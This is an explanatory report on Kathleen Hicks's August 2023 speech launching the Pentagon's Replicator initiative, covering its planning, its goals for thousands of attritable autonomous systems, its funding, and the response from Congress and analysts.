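# Kathleen Hicks's August 2023 speech launching the Replicator initiative

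## Why did Hicks give this speech in August 2023?

The Replicator initiative was a US Department of Defense effort to give American forces thousands of cheap uncrewed machines within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced it on 28 August 2023 in a keynote at the Emerging Technologies for Defense Conference in Washington, held by the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade body. Her stated aim was to help offset the numbers of ships, missiles and people in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

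Hicks became deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking official, in February 2021. Only the secretary and, under the secretary's authority, the deputy outrank all the department's competing civilian and military officials. A deputy can direct resources within the budget, settle disputes between offices and remove internal rules that slow projects. But only Congress can appropriate money, and in 2023 the Army, Navy and Air Force ran most of their own buying. Hicks therefore needed others to buy the thousands of drones she wanted, with money Congress had approved.

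The fullest account of how the plan came about is Hicks and Aaron Sherman's *Move Fast and Scale*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in June 2026. Sherman was Hicks's speechwriter and helped write the speech, and Hicks is now a senior fellow at the Belfer Center. They are judging their own work, partly from personal notes, and call the paper an "abridged insider account". Hicks's earlier speeches and press interviews support parts of it, but most of those interviews are with her or her colleagues. There are few other sources on the private planning meetings.

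### Terms, and the rule on autonomous weapons

"Attritable" is Pentagon jargon for a machine cheap enough that commanders can accept losing it, yet capable enough to be worth sending. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) defines attritable systems as comparatively low-cost ones for which the Defense Department tolerates a greater risk of loss. The category's boundaries are vague. DSIAC's *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems Conceptualization and Key Players* (2024), a Pentagon-sponsored technical survey, places attritable aircraft on a spectrum between crewed aircraft and expendable ones that are not expected to return. A month after the speech, one of the armed services was still asking for a definition that would not conflict with its other modernisation plans.

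An autonomous system can carry out some or all of a task without continuous human control. Some are weapons, but a drone that carries supplies or relays radio signals can also be autonomous. Hicks called the first systems Replicator would buy "all-domain attritable autonomous systems", or ADA2, where "all-domain" covers air, land, sea and space. "Mass" means military advantage from sheer numbers. The "valley of death" is a gap where promising military technology stalls, here mainly the gap between a working prototype and large-scale production.

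The Department of Defense already had a policy for armed systems, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and Hicks had approved an updated version that January. It requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated also need senior officials' approval before formal development and again before fielding. Some classes are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming attack.

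The January update changed little. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme, called it "a clarification, not a major change". Three years later, people still disagreed over what "autonomous weapons" means, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026).

### The problem as Hicks's office saw it

The first reason was China, which Hicks had called her top challenge when she entered office. Her staff worried about the breadth of its military build-up as much as about any single weapon. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon policy official who worked on Replicator, listed ships, submarines, drones and missiles in an interview for Air Force Times' *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (2025) and said China was "doing all of them simultaneously".

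American procurement was slow by comparison. Equipment often arrived more than ten years after a contract was signed, according to Air Force Times. Hicks and Sherman point to one well-known exception, the mine-resistant trucks that Secretary Robert Gates rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan. Gates had relied on proven technology, kept requirements to a minimum and overseen the work himself. But a former manager of that programme credited its success to steady support from the top and an almost unlimited budget, which he thought most programmes could never have. Hicks had no war to justify that kind of spending, and she wanted to buy newer technology.

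The war in Ukraine had meanwhile shown what cheap drones could do, but Ukrainian soldiers were mostly buying and modifying drones from DJI, a Chinese company with about 90 per cent of the consumer market. DJI also dominated the market for many components, so an American firm that wanted to build small drones for the military had to work around a Chinese supply chain. American companies made advanced drones, but in small numbers, largely because the Pentagon was a picky customer.

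The armed services had also long been reluctant to embrace uncrewed aircraft. Gates complained in his memoirs that he could hardly persuade Air Force leaders to treat the Predator and Reaper drones as a lasting part of their force. Hicks later watched the Navy lower its requirements for UCLASS, a carrier-launched surveillance and strike drone that became a refuelling aircraft, the MQ-25 Stingray. She and Sherman interpret this as cultural resistance. They also concede that the Navy's decision may have been the wisest one for that programme, so UCLASS is weaker evidence of prejudice against uncrewed aircraft than their account first suggests.

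Hicks had been working on the wider problem since 2021, when she asked Heidi Shyu, the department's chief technology officer, to map how an idea travels from the laboratory to the soldier. Shyu's map showed several valleys of death: between basic research and advanced development, between prototype and established programme, and between an established programme and production in useful numbers. At a meeting with companies and young Space Force officers in California in April 2022, Hicks noticed that she was no longer hearing new complaints, only well-known ones that nobody had fixed. *Deputy Defense Secretary* (Vergun, 2022) reports that in August 2022 she told a conference of the Pentagon's research agency that the department had to move from prototypes to fielding much faster.

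In her May 2023 *Keynote Address at the Ash Carter Exchange on Innovation and National Security*, Hicks said that "there should be a valley of death, and probably more than one", since not all ideas turn out to be good. According to C4ISRNET's *Replicator* (2023), retired Air Force general Clint Hinote recalled her making the same point to him in private a week before the Replicator speech. She objected that good systems were failing to cross the valley along with bad ones.

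Several reforms came before Replicator:

- An Innovation Steering Group, set up in March 2021, identified more than 40 barriers to innovation and gave named senior officials the job of removing the most important.
- The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve tested equipment that more than one service might use. Of its first 23 field-tested projects, nine were mature enough to pass to the services.
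- The Competitive Advantage Pathfinders, begun in April 2022, picked out existing programmes that had got stuck and sped them up by an average of two to four years.
- In April 2023 Secretary Lloyd Austin made the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the office that brings in commercial technology, report directly to him. He appointed Doug Beck, a former Apple executive, to run it.

These figures come from the department itself. Even if accurate, they show only a handful of projects moving faster, and none of the reforms had yet taken a new kind of weapon from prototype to mass production. Hicks and Sherman write that by 2023 the time seemed right to address that last gap. Hicks also saw the five-year spending plan starting in fiscal year 2025 as the Biden administration's last major chance to include autonomy throughout the defence budget. Congress would want evidence that the technology was mature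 and that industry could build it, and she had to produce that evidence before the fiscal year began in October 2024.

### From "The Thing" to Replicator

In June 2023 Joy Shanaberger, Hicks's senior adviser for innovation, proposed that the department's leaders concentrate on one "big bet", a capability that they would deliver soon and whose success would rally support for wider change. She had compared two of the earlier efforts and found that the Pathfinders, which pushed particular programmes towards delivery, had moved relatively quickly, while asking offices to improve their own procedures had produced less. Shanaberger first presented her idea as a "Trojan Horse". She and Hicks then worked on it for a few weeks, largely between themselves, under the name "The Thing".

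The Thing began as a method without a chosen subject. Hicks thought of uncrewed systems almost at once because she believed they lagged behind their potential, especially in the Pacific. Shanaberger sounded out trusted contacts in every service and got an encouraging response. Hicks consulted Austin, who supported the idea, and settled the goal, timeline and type of equipment with Admiral Christopher Grady, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Grady's involvement mattered because the vice chairman can speed the approval of military requirements, while the deputy secretary can move resources and remove bureaucratic obstacles.

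US Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war with China, had already put systems of this kind at the top of its list for DIU to accelerate. The public evidence of that request comes from Hicks's own side. Hicks visited the command in Hawaii that July, and Air Force Times describes her watching the command's troops experiment with new technology during 2023.

The team then had to decide how much it could promise. Horowitz, who had argued for years for what he calls "precise mass", helped to work this out. He and his colleagues looked for suitable systems, and software to connect them, in programmes that Congress had already funded or that the department had proposed for fiscal year 2024. Replicator would have to rely on those programmes for its first 12 months, but the department could include the second 12 months in its 2025 budget request. The team concluded that enough of the technology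 could be ready within two years, which led to the phrase "multiple thousands in multiple domains".

Hicks and Sherman describe this as a first-order assessment, and they publish no list of candidate systems and no calculation. The services were to nominate systems after the launch, so the plan had a deadline and a rough target number before anyone had decided which systems would count towards it. This is consistent with an Air Force Times report that Hicks's staff were not entirely sure how the programme would work when she announced it.

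The name came from a practice borrowed from Amazon of writing the press release and the answers to likely questions before developing the product. Shanaberger recalled a machine in Christopher Nolan's film *The Prestige* that duplicates top hats. That reminded Sherman of the replicators in *Star Trek*, which produce objects on demand, and "Replicator" became his favourite on a list he drew up with another adviser, Margaret Mullins. Hicks briefly considered leaving the initiative unnamed and talking only about ADA2. She came round to Sherman's choice because it covered both aims, making machines in quantity and creating a process the department could repeat for other problems, and because people outside defence would understand it.

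### Finding money between budgets

When Shanaberger made her proposal in June 2023, the department had already sent Congress its request for fiscal year 2024, and Hicks had described its contents publicly in May. The next request would go to Congress in spring 2024 and could provide no money before fiscal year 2025 began that October. An initiative launched in August 2023 with a deadline of 18 to 24 months would spend more than half its time waiting for that money.

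Late budgets made this worse. When Congress misses the October deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which largely limits spending to existing amounts and purposes. By Hicks and Sherman's count, the department had spent nearly five years in total under such resolutions since 2011.

The department had been asking for more freedom to begin projects between budgets. In late July 2023, a month before the speech, the Senate Appropriations Committee objected in the report accompanying its 2024 defence bill. It wrote that blanket authority for "new starts", programmes Congress has not yet funded, would "undermine the constitutional authority of the Congress" over spending. The committee added that the defence committees typically approve most new starts requested mid-year. It also wrote that the department had not fully used its existing power to move money from one purpose to another,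 known as reprogramming, which requires congressional approval above a set amount. The committee also preferred to leave buying decisions with the services.

Hicks's team took this as a set of conditions it could meet. The services would run the programmes, rather than a new central office, and DIU would coordinate. The money could come from the enacted 2023 budget, the 2024 budget once Congress passed it, and the 2025 request, which the department was still writing. In the 2023 and 2024 budgets, the department could use funds already in suitable programmes or reprogramme other funds into them. House appropriators were friendlier and wanted to give DIU more money with fewer restrictions, so some of DIU's funds could help too.

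The team privately estimated that Replicator would cost about $500 million in the first year, from existing or reprogrammable funds, and another $500 million in the 2025 budget. That is consistent with the later sums listed by the Congressional Research Service: a $300 million reprogramming request for 2023, $200 million in the 2024 appropriations and a $500 million request for 2025. But those sums were public long before Hicks and Sherman published this estimate, so the match cannot confirm what the team believed in August 2023.

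### Nineteen days of drafting

In July, Hicks received the invitation to speak at the conference and a paper from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. In the paper, the board called for "bold leadership" from the top to speed up the adoption of technology. Hicks telephoned several people who had written it, and one told her that earlier reforms had mostly failed in execution, for instance because nobody funded the stated priorities.

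Hicks and Sherman worked on the speech almost every day for 19 days, including weekends, exchanging drafts and talking over secure phones because their schedules kept them apart. The text grew so long that they moved much of the detail about Replicator into a second speech, on 6 September. Hicks and Shanaberger also prepared a classified white paper for people inside the government, and the team wrote a short set of questions and answers for press officers to use after the launch.

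Austin, Grady, the small planning team and two groups of senior directors on the National Security Council staff read the full speech in advance. Hicks's aides also talked to trusted advisers of the service secretaries and of the under secretaries for research and for acquisition. Hicks made her last edits on Sunday 27 August. That evening her staff sent the final text to key people in the front offices of those secretaries and under secretaries, who had one night to read it.

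Hicks chose secrecy because she had seen other leaders' ideas delayed or watered down as they passed from office to office for comment, and she thought a public promise would be hard to take back. Air Force Times gives the same motive, that she did not want bureaucracy to stifle the idea, though its reporting draws on Hicks and her colleagues. Complaints from inside the department followed within days.

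Hicks and Sherman answer that the department's leaders had agreed to the concept. Before the launch, the services, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands had all reviewed the charter of the Deputy's Innovation Steering Group (DISG), through which Hicks and Grady would oversee the work. The charter provided for the group to take on one operational problem at a time, in 18-month sprints, and set out the conditions for choosing each problem. It did not include the name Replicator or say that the first problem would be attritable autonomy. Hicks and Grady had already made that choice, so the officials who approved the charter had agreed only to a procedure for making it. Congress was even less involved in the plan, as Hicks's team left the detailed talks about money until after the speech.

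## What did the speech argue, and what exactly did it promise?

Hicks called her speech "The Urgency to Innovate", and Replicator was only part of it. Near the start, she said the words "warfighter, deliver, speed, and scale" were at the core of how she and Austin had tried to drive innovation, according to EX2's *US DepSec Kathleen Hicks launches Replicator Initiative to speed-up defence innovation*. She then contrasted China with America's "relatively slow and lumbering" Cold War rival and introduced Replicator as another "big bet".

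### From China's mass to American mass

Hicks said China's biggest advantage was mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people." She added that Russia had seemed to have the same advantage before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 (Defence Connect, *US officials detail ‘Replicator’ plan for attritable autonomous systems*, 2023). She implied that superior numbers had not been enough for Russia to win.

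Hicks then said that the strategies that won America's wars had rarely "relied solely on matching an adversary" ship for ship and shot for shot. The word "solely" makes this hard to dispute, but it also means the claim does not prove much. The United States won the Second World War in the Pacific partly by building far more ships and aircraft than Japan, and Hicks herself mentioned mobilising the economy. The history shows that America has combined ingenuity with heavy production, but not that ingenuity can make up for producing less, which was the problem in 2023, when China's shipyards were building far more than America's.

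Hicks said the United States would answer the PLA "with mass of our own", which would be "harder to plan for, harder to hit, harder to beat". An enemy can justify firing several expensive missiles at one destroyer, but not at each of several hundred cheap drones spread over a wide area. She wanted machines that were "small, smart, cheap, and many" to work alongside platforms that were "large, exquisite, expensive, and few" ("exquisite" is Pentagon jargon for highly sophisticated). She said America still benefited from the big platforms. Hicks and Sherman write that people asked afterwards whether she thought cheap systems would be enough to prevail against the PLA, and that she did not think so.

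Much of her evidence came from Ukraine, where she said technology from commercial and non-traditional companies had proved it could be "decisive in defending against modern military aggression". TWZ (2023), a defence news site, lists her examples as Starlink, a satellite communications network; Switchblade, a small drone that circles until it finds a target and crashes into it; and commercial satellite imagery. Only Switchblade resembles the systems Replicator was likely to buy. The satellites are good evidence for buying commercial technology in general, but they do not show that thousands of cheap drones can offset a larger army. Much of the wartime evidence for her case came after the speech, since Ukraine, Russia and Iran had only just begun to scale up production of attritable systems in the summer of 2023, according to Hicks and Sherman.

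Ukraine is also an imperfect guide to the western Pacific. Ukrainian troops can launch small drones from near the front line and get supplies by road and rail. The smaller version of Switchblade flies about 10 kilometres. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and the American bases on Guam are about 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan. A drone for that region needs a long range, which makes it more expensive, or a ship or aircraft to carry it close to the fighting, which may put a crew at risk. Hicks assumed that the lesson would apply there too. She still drew on Ukraine in December 2024, calling it "a window into how future wars will be waged" (Joseph Clark, *Hicks Discusses Future Character of Warfare in London Keynote Address*, 2024).

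The argument also needs a reason why China could not respond in kind, since DJI and other Chinese companies already dominated small-drone production. Hicks asserted that American ingenuity was the one advantage China could "never blunt, steal, or copy", as quoted in VOA's *Innovation Key to U.S. Defense in Competition with the PRC*. Hicks and Sherman explain their secrecy about Replicator partly by China's record of industrial theft, so they evidently thought China could copy the machines, if not the ingenuity behind them.

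### What cheap autonomous systems would add

Hicks said the new systems would be less expensive than the crewed ones the Pentagon usually bought. *Innovation Strategy to Counter China's Military Buildup*, Joseph Clark's 2023 report for the Pentagon's news service, paraphrases her as saying that existing autonomous systems had already proved cheaper than crewed platforms. Manufacturers could also produce them "closer to the tactical edge", meaning near the fighting. TWZ concluded that nobody could yet tell what Replicator's systems might cost. Even if each machine is cheap, a mission may not be, because its cost also depends on how many machines it takes to do the work of one crewed ship or aircraft.

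The claim that uncrewed machines would put fewer people in the line of fire is easier to accept, because they have no crew. But people still have to launch, supply and repair them, and in a war with China they might have to do so within range of Chinese missiles.

Hicks also said that the department could change or improve these systems "with substantially shorter lead times". She explained in her September speech that the military might use such a system for three to five years, compared with 30 to 50 for a ship or aircraft. The Pentagon could therefore soon replace a drone that the enemy had learned to jam, but it would also have to pay for replacements every few years.

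The benefit that depends most on autonomy is being able to operate when communications are poor. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link to its operator, so an enemy can often stop it by jamming the link. An autonomous drone can carry on using its own sensors and software. If many drones share the work, losing a few need not end the mission. Hicks called these "resilient distributed systems" and said they would help overcome China's "anti-access/area-denial" defences, the missiles, sensors and other weapons meant to keep American forces out of the region. The Pentagon abbreviates that phrase to A2/AD, and Hicks and Sherman confirm that ADA2 was a play on it.

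TWZ wrote that connecting and keeping track of so many different systems would probably be the biggest challenge. Their sensors could collect enough data to clog the available bandwidth unless the military processed much of it on board or nearby. Processing it on board would require better computers and software, which would make it harder to keep the systems cheap.

### Deterrence and the assurance about AI

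The aim was to prevent a war. Hicks wanted China's leaders to wake up every day, consider the risks of aggression and conclude that "today is not the day", through 2027, 2035, 2049 and beyond. Those years are milestones in China's military plans: the PLA's centenary, the target for completing its modernisation, and the target for becoming a "world-class" force. She added that "competition does not mean conflict".

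This kind of deterrence works by convincing an opponent that an attack would probably fail. China's leaders would therefore have to believe in the new systems, but Hicks wanted to hide what they were. Hicks and Sherman write that they tried to meet both needs by publicising the general intent and timetable while withholding the details. They had also consulted intelligence experts on wording that would suit different audiences, including the PLA.

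A drone that the military uses for three to five years cannot deter anyone in 2049. To maintain deterrence that long, the Pentagon would have to keep producing new systems quickly, so the deterrence argument depends on Hicks's plan to make the process repeatable as well as on the first few thousand machines.

Hicks briefly addressed artificial intelligence, saying the Pentagon would develop and field Replicator's systems in line with its "responsible and ethical approach". She said it had been a world leader in this approach for over a decade. The machines would "empower our warfighters" without overpowering them, which she presented as another advantage over China. TWZ took her remarks to suggest that people might still decide when to use lethal force. But in the remarks TWZ quotes, she did not promise any particular degree of human control beyond existing policy, which included the directive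 on autonomous weapons that she had updated in January. Her assurance is also in some tension with her claim that the systems would help when communications fail, because a commander may be unable to recall a drone that keeps working without its radio link.

### The goal, phrase by phrase

Hicks gave the Pentagon 18 to 24 months to field ADA2 systems "at a scale of multiple thousands, in multiple domains". She admitted that this was "easier said than done".

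The deadline is the clearest part of the promise. Counting from 28 August 2023, 18 months ended on 28 February 2025 and 24 months ended on 28 August 2025. The Pentagon later used the longer period, giving the deadline as "August of 2025" when it announced further Replicator systems in November 2024. Others first used the shorter one. At a House Armed Services Committee hearing in October 2023, the subcommittee chairman, Mike Gallagher, said about 10 per cent of the 18-month timeline had already gone. The two figures match the DISG's 18-month sprints and the planning team's two-year estimate.

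The whole window fell after 20 January 2025, when the presidential term ended. Unless President Biden won re-election and kept Hicks on, someone else would have to finish the work.

"Multiple thousands" implies at least 2,000 and sets no upper limit. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon had to field thousands in each domain or thousands altogether. Hicks gave no baseline, so it was unclear whether drones that the services already planned to buy would count. The number also gives little indication of what kind of machine the Pentagon would field. If the $1 billion that her team privately expected all went to hardware, 2,000 systems would cost an average of $500,000 each, and 9,000 about $110,000 each.

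"Multiple domains" is a weaker commitment than the "all-domain" in ADA2, because air and sea systems alone would satisfy it. Hicks named no models, as the services had yet to nominate any. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, William Greenwalt, an acquisition specialist, listed missions for uncrewed aircraft that ranged from surveillance and resupply to refuelling, electronic warfare and strategic bombing. He said that ground and sea systems could do similar work, and that any of these missions could be appropriate for Replicator. A small scouting drone and an ocean-going boat might therefore each count as one system.

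Hicks set no minimum level of autonomy. An aircraft that flies itself between points chosen by an operator could count as autonomous, and so could one that searches for its own targets.

Hicks's other remarks make the meaning of "field" a little clearer. Answering questions after the speech, she talked about getting thousands of systems "in the hands of warfighters" within the period. In September, as ExecutiveGov quotes her, she said "delivered to warfighters". By either wording, signing a contract or finishing a drone at the factory would not be enough. But she did not specify whether troops had to be trained to use the systems, or whether the systems had to be in the Pacific or work together.

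Some of this vagueness was deliberate, since a list of models and quantities would have helped China prepare. But it also meant the Pentagon could have met the literal goal with 2,000 small quadcopters and a few uncrewed boats, which would have done little to counter China's fleet. A few hundred long-range systems might have been more useful in the Pacific but would have fallen far short of the target.

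### A process to repeat

Hicks's second goal was for the Pentagon to replicate "how we will achieve" mass production, so that it could later scale up whatever other technology it needed, "again and again and again". Breaking Defense's *'Replicator' revealed* (2023) describes this as a change of culture as much as of technology. DIU's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023) later defined Replicator as a department-wide process, with attritable autonomous systems as its "first iteration".

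The Pentagon could achieve either goal without the other. Hicks and Grady might push thousands of drones through by personal attention but leave no procedure that worked without them. Or the department might learn to buy faster but still deliver too few drones by August 2025. Hicks set no number for the second goal and did not explain how anyone would tell when the culture had changed. The closest she came to a measure was in September, when she said the department would also use the next 18 months to choose another operational problem to work on in the 18 months after that.

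In the question session, Hicks said she was concentrating on production because the department had "some solutions in place" for many of the obstacles to innovation, but scaling up new technology "still feels quite elusive". She acknowledged that the plan was "not without risk" and asked, "what's leadership without big bets and making something happen?" She was defending risk-taking in general, and gave the audience no way to judge how large this risk was.

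She said she would "personally" oversee the effort with Grady, and called the DISG its "driving engine". Asked what Replicator would produce, she said only that she would work "very closely" with the combatant commanders, who lead American forces in each region, on their operational problems. She promised details "in the coming weeks" but warned that the Pentagon would be "cagey" about what it shared, particularly with China. The secrecy was awkward for an audience of defence companies, many of which would presumably want to bid.

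### The companion speech of 6 September

Nine days later, Hicks presented the second half of the material in a speech titled "Unpacking the Replicator Initiative" at the Defense News Conference in Arlington, Virginia. She said she had come with some answers. Hicks and Sherman regard the two speeches as a single whole.

Several of the speech's promises concerned money and organisation. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) quotes Hicks saying that Replicator was "not a new program of record". A program of record has its own established place in the Pentagon's budget and plans. Replicator would create no new bureaucracy and would use existing funding and authorities. "Not all problems need new money", she said. She also ruled out a joint programme office. In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ Plan To Build On Existing UAS Programs*, Everstine took this to mean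 that the aim was to speed up or enlarge existing programmes rather than begin large new purchases.

Hicks's promise not to ask for new money applied only to fiscal year 2024. DefenseScoop's *Hicks shares new details on DOD's vision for Replicator autonomous systems* (2023) notes that she did not say whether she would ask for new money after that, or which existing funds she would use. Her team already planned to ask for new money in the 2025 request, so her statement was accurate but incomplete.

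Hicks still named no systems for Replicator to buy, but she asked the audience to imagine several uses:

- At sea, groups of self-propelled, solar-powered craft would carry sensors and send back information in near-real time.
- On land, vehicles would deliver supplies, scout ahead of troops or guard military sites.
- In orbit, satellites launched "scores at a time" would be too numerous for an enemy to eliminate.
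- In the air, "flocks" of drones would fly at different altitudes on a range of missions. Larger aircraft could release them, troops could launch them from land or sea, or they could take off by themselves.

Launching drones from larger aircraft would at least partly solve the problem of Pacific distances, though the aircraft would have to fly close enough to release them. Most of her other examples involved gathering information or moving supplies, and she stressed that ADA2 was "not synonymous" with weapons. For armed systems, she repeated that humans would remain responsible for the use of force and said the Pentagon had used autonomy responsibly for decades. Her examples were Aegis destroyers and Phalanx, a gun that can automatically shoot down missiles approaching the ship or base it protects. These are defensive systems with people nearby to supervise them, so they are weak evidence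 that the military could supervise thousands of mobile drones spread across an ocean.

Hicks denied that new intelligence about Chinese plans for Taiwan had prompted the two-year timeline. The systems would have to be mature enough to use at scale, and she gave examples to show that suitable technology was coming. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *DoD Replicator Low Cost Autonomy Initiative is Not a New Program*, these included the Navy's Task Force 59, which was operating sail drones and wave gliders in the Middle East, and demonstrations at Northern Edge, a large military exercise in Alaska. The examples support her claim that the services had working autonomous systems, but they don't show that such systems could be produced in the thousands.

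The timetable was therefore the least supported part of the promise. Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, wrote in his testimony for the October hearing that there was "little evidence" that the Pentagon and its suppliers could field thousands of "operationally relevant" uncrewed systems in two years. He argued that the Pentagon had bought so few that companies had little reason to expand their factories, and that some that did had lost money or left the business. Hicks had told her August audience that with enough leadership, energy, urgency and focus, "we can get it done". She and Sherman maintain that their preparatory work showed the goal to be realistic, but concede that going from minimal production to thousands of systems in two years, without supplemental funds, had "no notable precedent".

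## How was the announcement received?

The night before the speech, Hicks's staff told reporters to expect a "major announcement", but few people outside her circle knew what it would be. Defense News' *Replicator an inside look at the Pentagon's ambitious drone program* (2023) draws on interviews with more than 20 defence executives and investors, none of whom knew Replicator was coming. One venture capitalist compared the news to "a really, really strong sucker punch". Several congressional aides said neither they nor their members had advance notice, and some learned of it from the press. According to a former official, Pentagon acquisition staff in the audience huddled in the hallway after the speech to improvise talking points.

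The first press reports spread the news well beyond the defence trade but got some of it wrong. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon to produce thousands of autonomous weapon systems to counter China* (2023) presented Hicks's description of China's advantage, "More ships. More missiles. More people", as her plan for America. After the September speech, The Hill's *Pentagon's new AI drone initiative seeks 'game-changing shift' to global defense* described "thousands of weapons systems powered by artificial intelligence", although Hicks had said that many of the machines would not be weapons. Hicks and Sherman recall having to correct other misunderstandings, including the idea that the department was trying to bypass Congress.

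Many people liked the idea but doubted that the Pentagon could carry it out. Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, called it a "great concept, but the specifics matter". Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, thought it "very, very important", but he had reason to be cautious. His own Third Offset initiative, an earlier search for a technical advantage over China, had influenced defence strategy without significantly changing what the Pentagon bought.

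Inside the department, the combatant commands responded most warmly. When the DISG met in late September, several of them offered lists of systems they had already tried, and some volunteered to test more. Some service leaders, who would have to buy the systems, wanted more market research first.

### Where would the money come from?

On 13 October, *The Washington Post*'s editorial board called Replicator's goals "unimaginably fast" and "long overdue", but argued that the plan would make more sense if it came with funding. Hicks and Sherman, who quote the editorial, say the board wanted $250 million.

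Six days later a House Armed Services subcommittee questioned three outside experts but no Pentagon officials, in a hearing transcribed in the committee's *Can It Work?* (2024). The chairman, Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, said "I want this to work", but he worried that if Replicator needed no new money, missile programmes would become its "bill payers". He named several missiles that American forces would need in the Pacific, including the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, and complained that the country was still making critical munitions at "minimum sustaining rates". Gallagher said he would choose long-range missiles if a defence secretary could force through only one thing in 18 months.

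Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute agreed there was a real danger that the Pentagon would take money from munitions to fund Replicator, because it would have to find uncommitted money and munitions accounts are relatively easy to cut. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said that years of such cuts had already strained the missile factories. He would rather have cut ground forces and older short-range combat aircraft. Scharre was also Replicator's strongest supporter on the panel. His written testimony, CNAS's *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* (2023), calls the effort "not only valuable" but "necessary" to reverse a "death spiral" of rising costs and shrinking numbers of major weapons.

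Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, then asked the witnesses to set priorities. Clark said it might be worth giving up "three or four or five or six additional missiles" to get the drones started, as a hedge against an invasion of Taiwan. That many missiles would have covered only a small part of Replicator's eventual cost, so his answer did not settle how large a trade would be acceptable.

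The third witness, William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, made the most detailed case against relying on existing funds. In *DOD's Replicator Program*, Greenwalt (2023) called the budget a "zero-sum game" that would tempt the services to act in ways that left Hicks with a weaker list of projects to choose from. They might nominate complex projects that they wanted to develop but could not field in two years. Or they might hide drones that were ready for production, fearing that any project Hicks's team rejected would lose its money to one the team chose.

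Greenwalt also pointed out that manufacturers start tooling up only once they have the money, and then take 18 to 24 months to build a production line, which was all the time Hicks had allowed. A company could hardly deliver in time unless it already had a line running or invested before it had a contract. Greenwalt added, with some irony, that the government might have to buy foreign drone parts secretly.

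Gallagher thought money could be found. Citing Greenwalt's research, he said the Pentagon had lost $127 billion of buying power in a decade because it had failed to spend appropriations before they expired.

Hicks responded to questions about Replicator's funding at a breakfast with reporters on 21 November (Defense Writers Group, 2023). She said "the money is in the programs", meaning those already under way. She had told Gallagher that she would not take money from long-range strike systems or critical munitions, because the drones would complement them. She also said "it is not a lot of money".

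### How much was it?

At the same breakfast Hicks said she expected "something like less than .5 percent of the defense budget". Half a per cent of the roughly $840 billion budget is more than $4 billion. But when a reporter asked whether she meant Replicator, she said the figure was "probably in this space in general", meaning attritable autonomy as a whole. (The transcript has "five percent" in this reply, which would be over $40 billion and is presumably a slip.) She added that Replicator had no programme cost in the usual sense, and that the department could only add up, mostly in retrospect, the value of the systems it had helped.

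Defense News correctly described the November figure, less than 0.5 per cent of the defence budget, as the eventual share for all attritable autonomy programmes. Hicks and Sherman drop "less than" and present "about 0.5 percent" as Hicks's public description of Replicator's cost. Their own private estimate had been $500 million a year, or about 0.06 per cent of the budget. Applying the November figure to Replicator alone would make it seem about eight times as expensive as it was.

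The Pentagon gave its first official price for Replicator on 11 March 2024. It planned to spend $1 billion, split evenly between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. According to *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator* (Robertson, 2024), the Pentagon's comptroller said the 2025 half was already in the budget request, but where it appeared was classified. A few days earlier, the Navy's deputy for budgets had told reporters that his service's request included Replicator money. The Navy then issued a correction saying he had "conflated" it with money for other projects.

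Later that month Congress passed the 2024 defence appropriation, which specified "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator, spread across several budget lines. Hicks and Sherman say the total was higher. The Pentagon had asked to reprogram money from 2023 accounts that were being spent slowly. Rather than wait for four committees to review the request, the appropriators cancelled that money and appropriated it again for Replicator. So for the first year Hicks largely kept her word about using existing funds, though she needed Congress to act and the money came seven months into a 24-month plan.

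Gallagher seems to have been reassured. After a classified briefing, he told a reporter that Replicator was "moving in the right direction". Hicks and Sherman write that trading missiles for drones was never considered, but they do not name the accounts that lost money, so outsiders cannot verify this.

Funding went less smoothly in the second year. The Pentagon requested new money for 2025, but Congress never passed a regular defence appropriation for that year. According to Hicks and Sherman, a $500 million item in the budget law of 4 July 2025 made up the gap, eight weeks before the 24 months ran out. The money existed, as Hicks had said it would, but her critics were right that a plan with this deadline was highly vulnerable to problems in the budget process.

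The $1 billion would cover an average of $500,000 each for 2,000 systems, or $200,000 each for 5,000. The Pentagon later planned on 2,500 to 3,000 systems, according to Air Force Times, which works out at roughly $330,000 to $400,000 each. These figures are the most the $1 billion could pay per machine, since some of it went on software, testing and integration. The true average could exceed them only if the services added their own money, as they later did for some systems.

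Hicks had said in November that she expected prices in the tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, not millions, so her budget and her target were compatible. But the budget left little room for anything large, since a single $5 million boat would have cost as much as 25 drones at $200,000 each.

### Would large numbers help?

Clark supported Replicator's aim of solving commanders' immediate problems, but thought that mass was the wrong goal. He told the House Armed Services Committee that China would be fighting near home and could produce targets for less than the United States would spend to hit them. He wanted uncrewed systems that commanders could combine in new ways, so that Chinese planners would not know what to expect. Hicks had similarly said that American mass would be "harder to plan for", so they mainly disagreed about whether a target of "multiple thousands" would serve that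 purpose.

He also worried about who would make the machines work together. As he understood the plan, DIU would buy the vehicles and hand them to the services, which have a poor record of connecting their equipment with one another's. A reporter raised a similar problem with Hicks in November, saying a maker of robotic boats had told him that 500 of them could follow one another in formation tomorrow, but that the more complex behaviour everyone wanted was a long way off.

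Hicks replied that software was the key and that it improves much faster than vehicles. She again cited Task Force 59, where engineers and sailors were revising the technology together. It was a reasonable example of the method, but the task force had just over 20 maritime drones.

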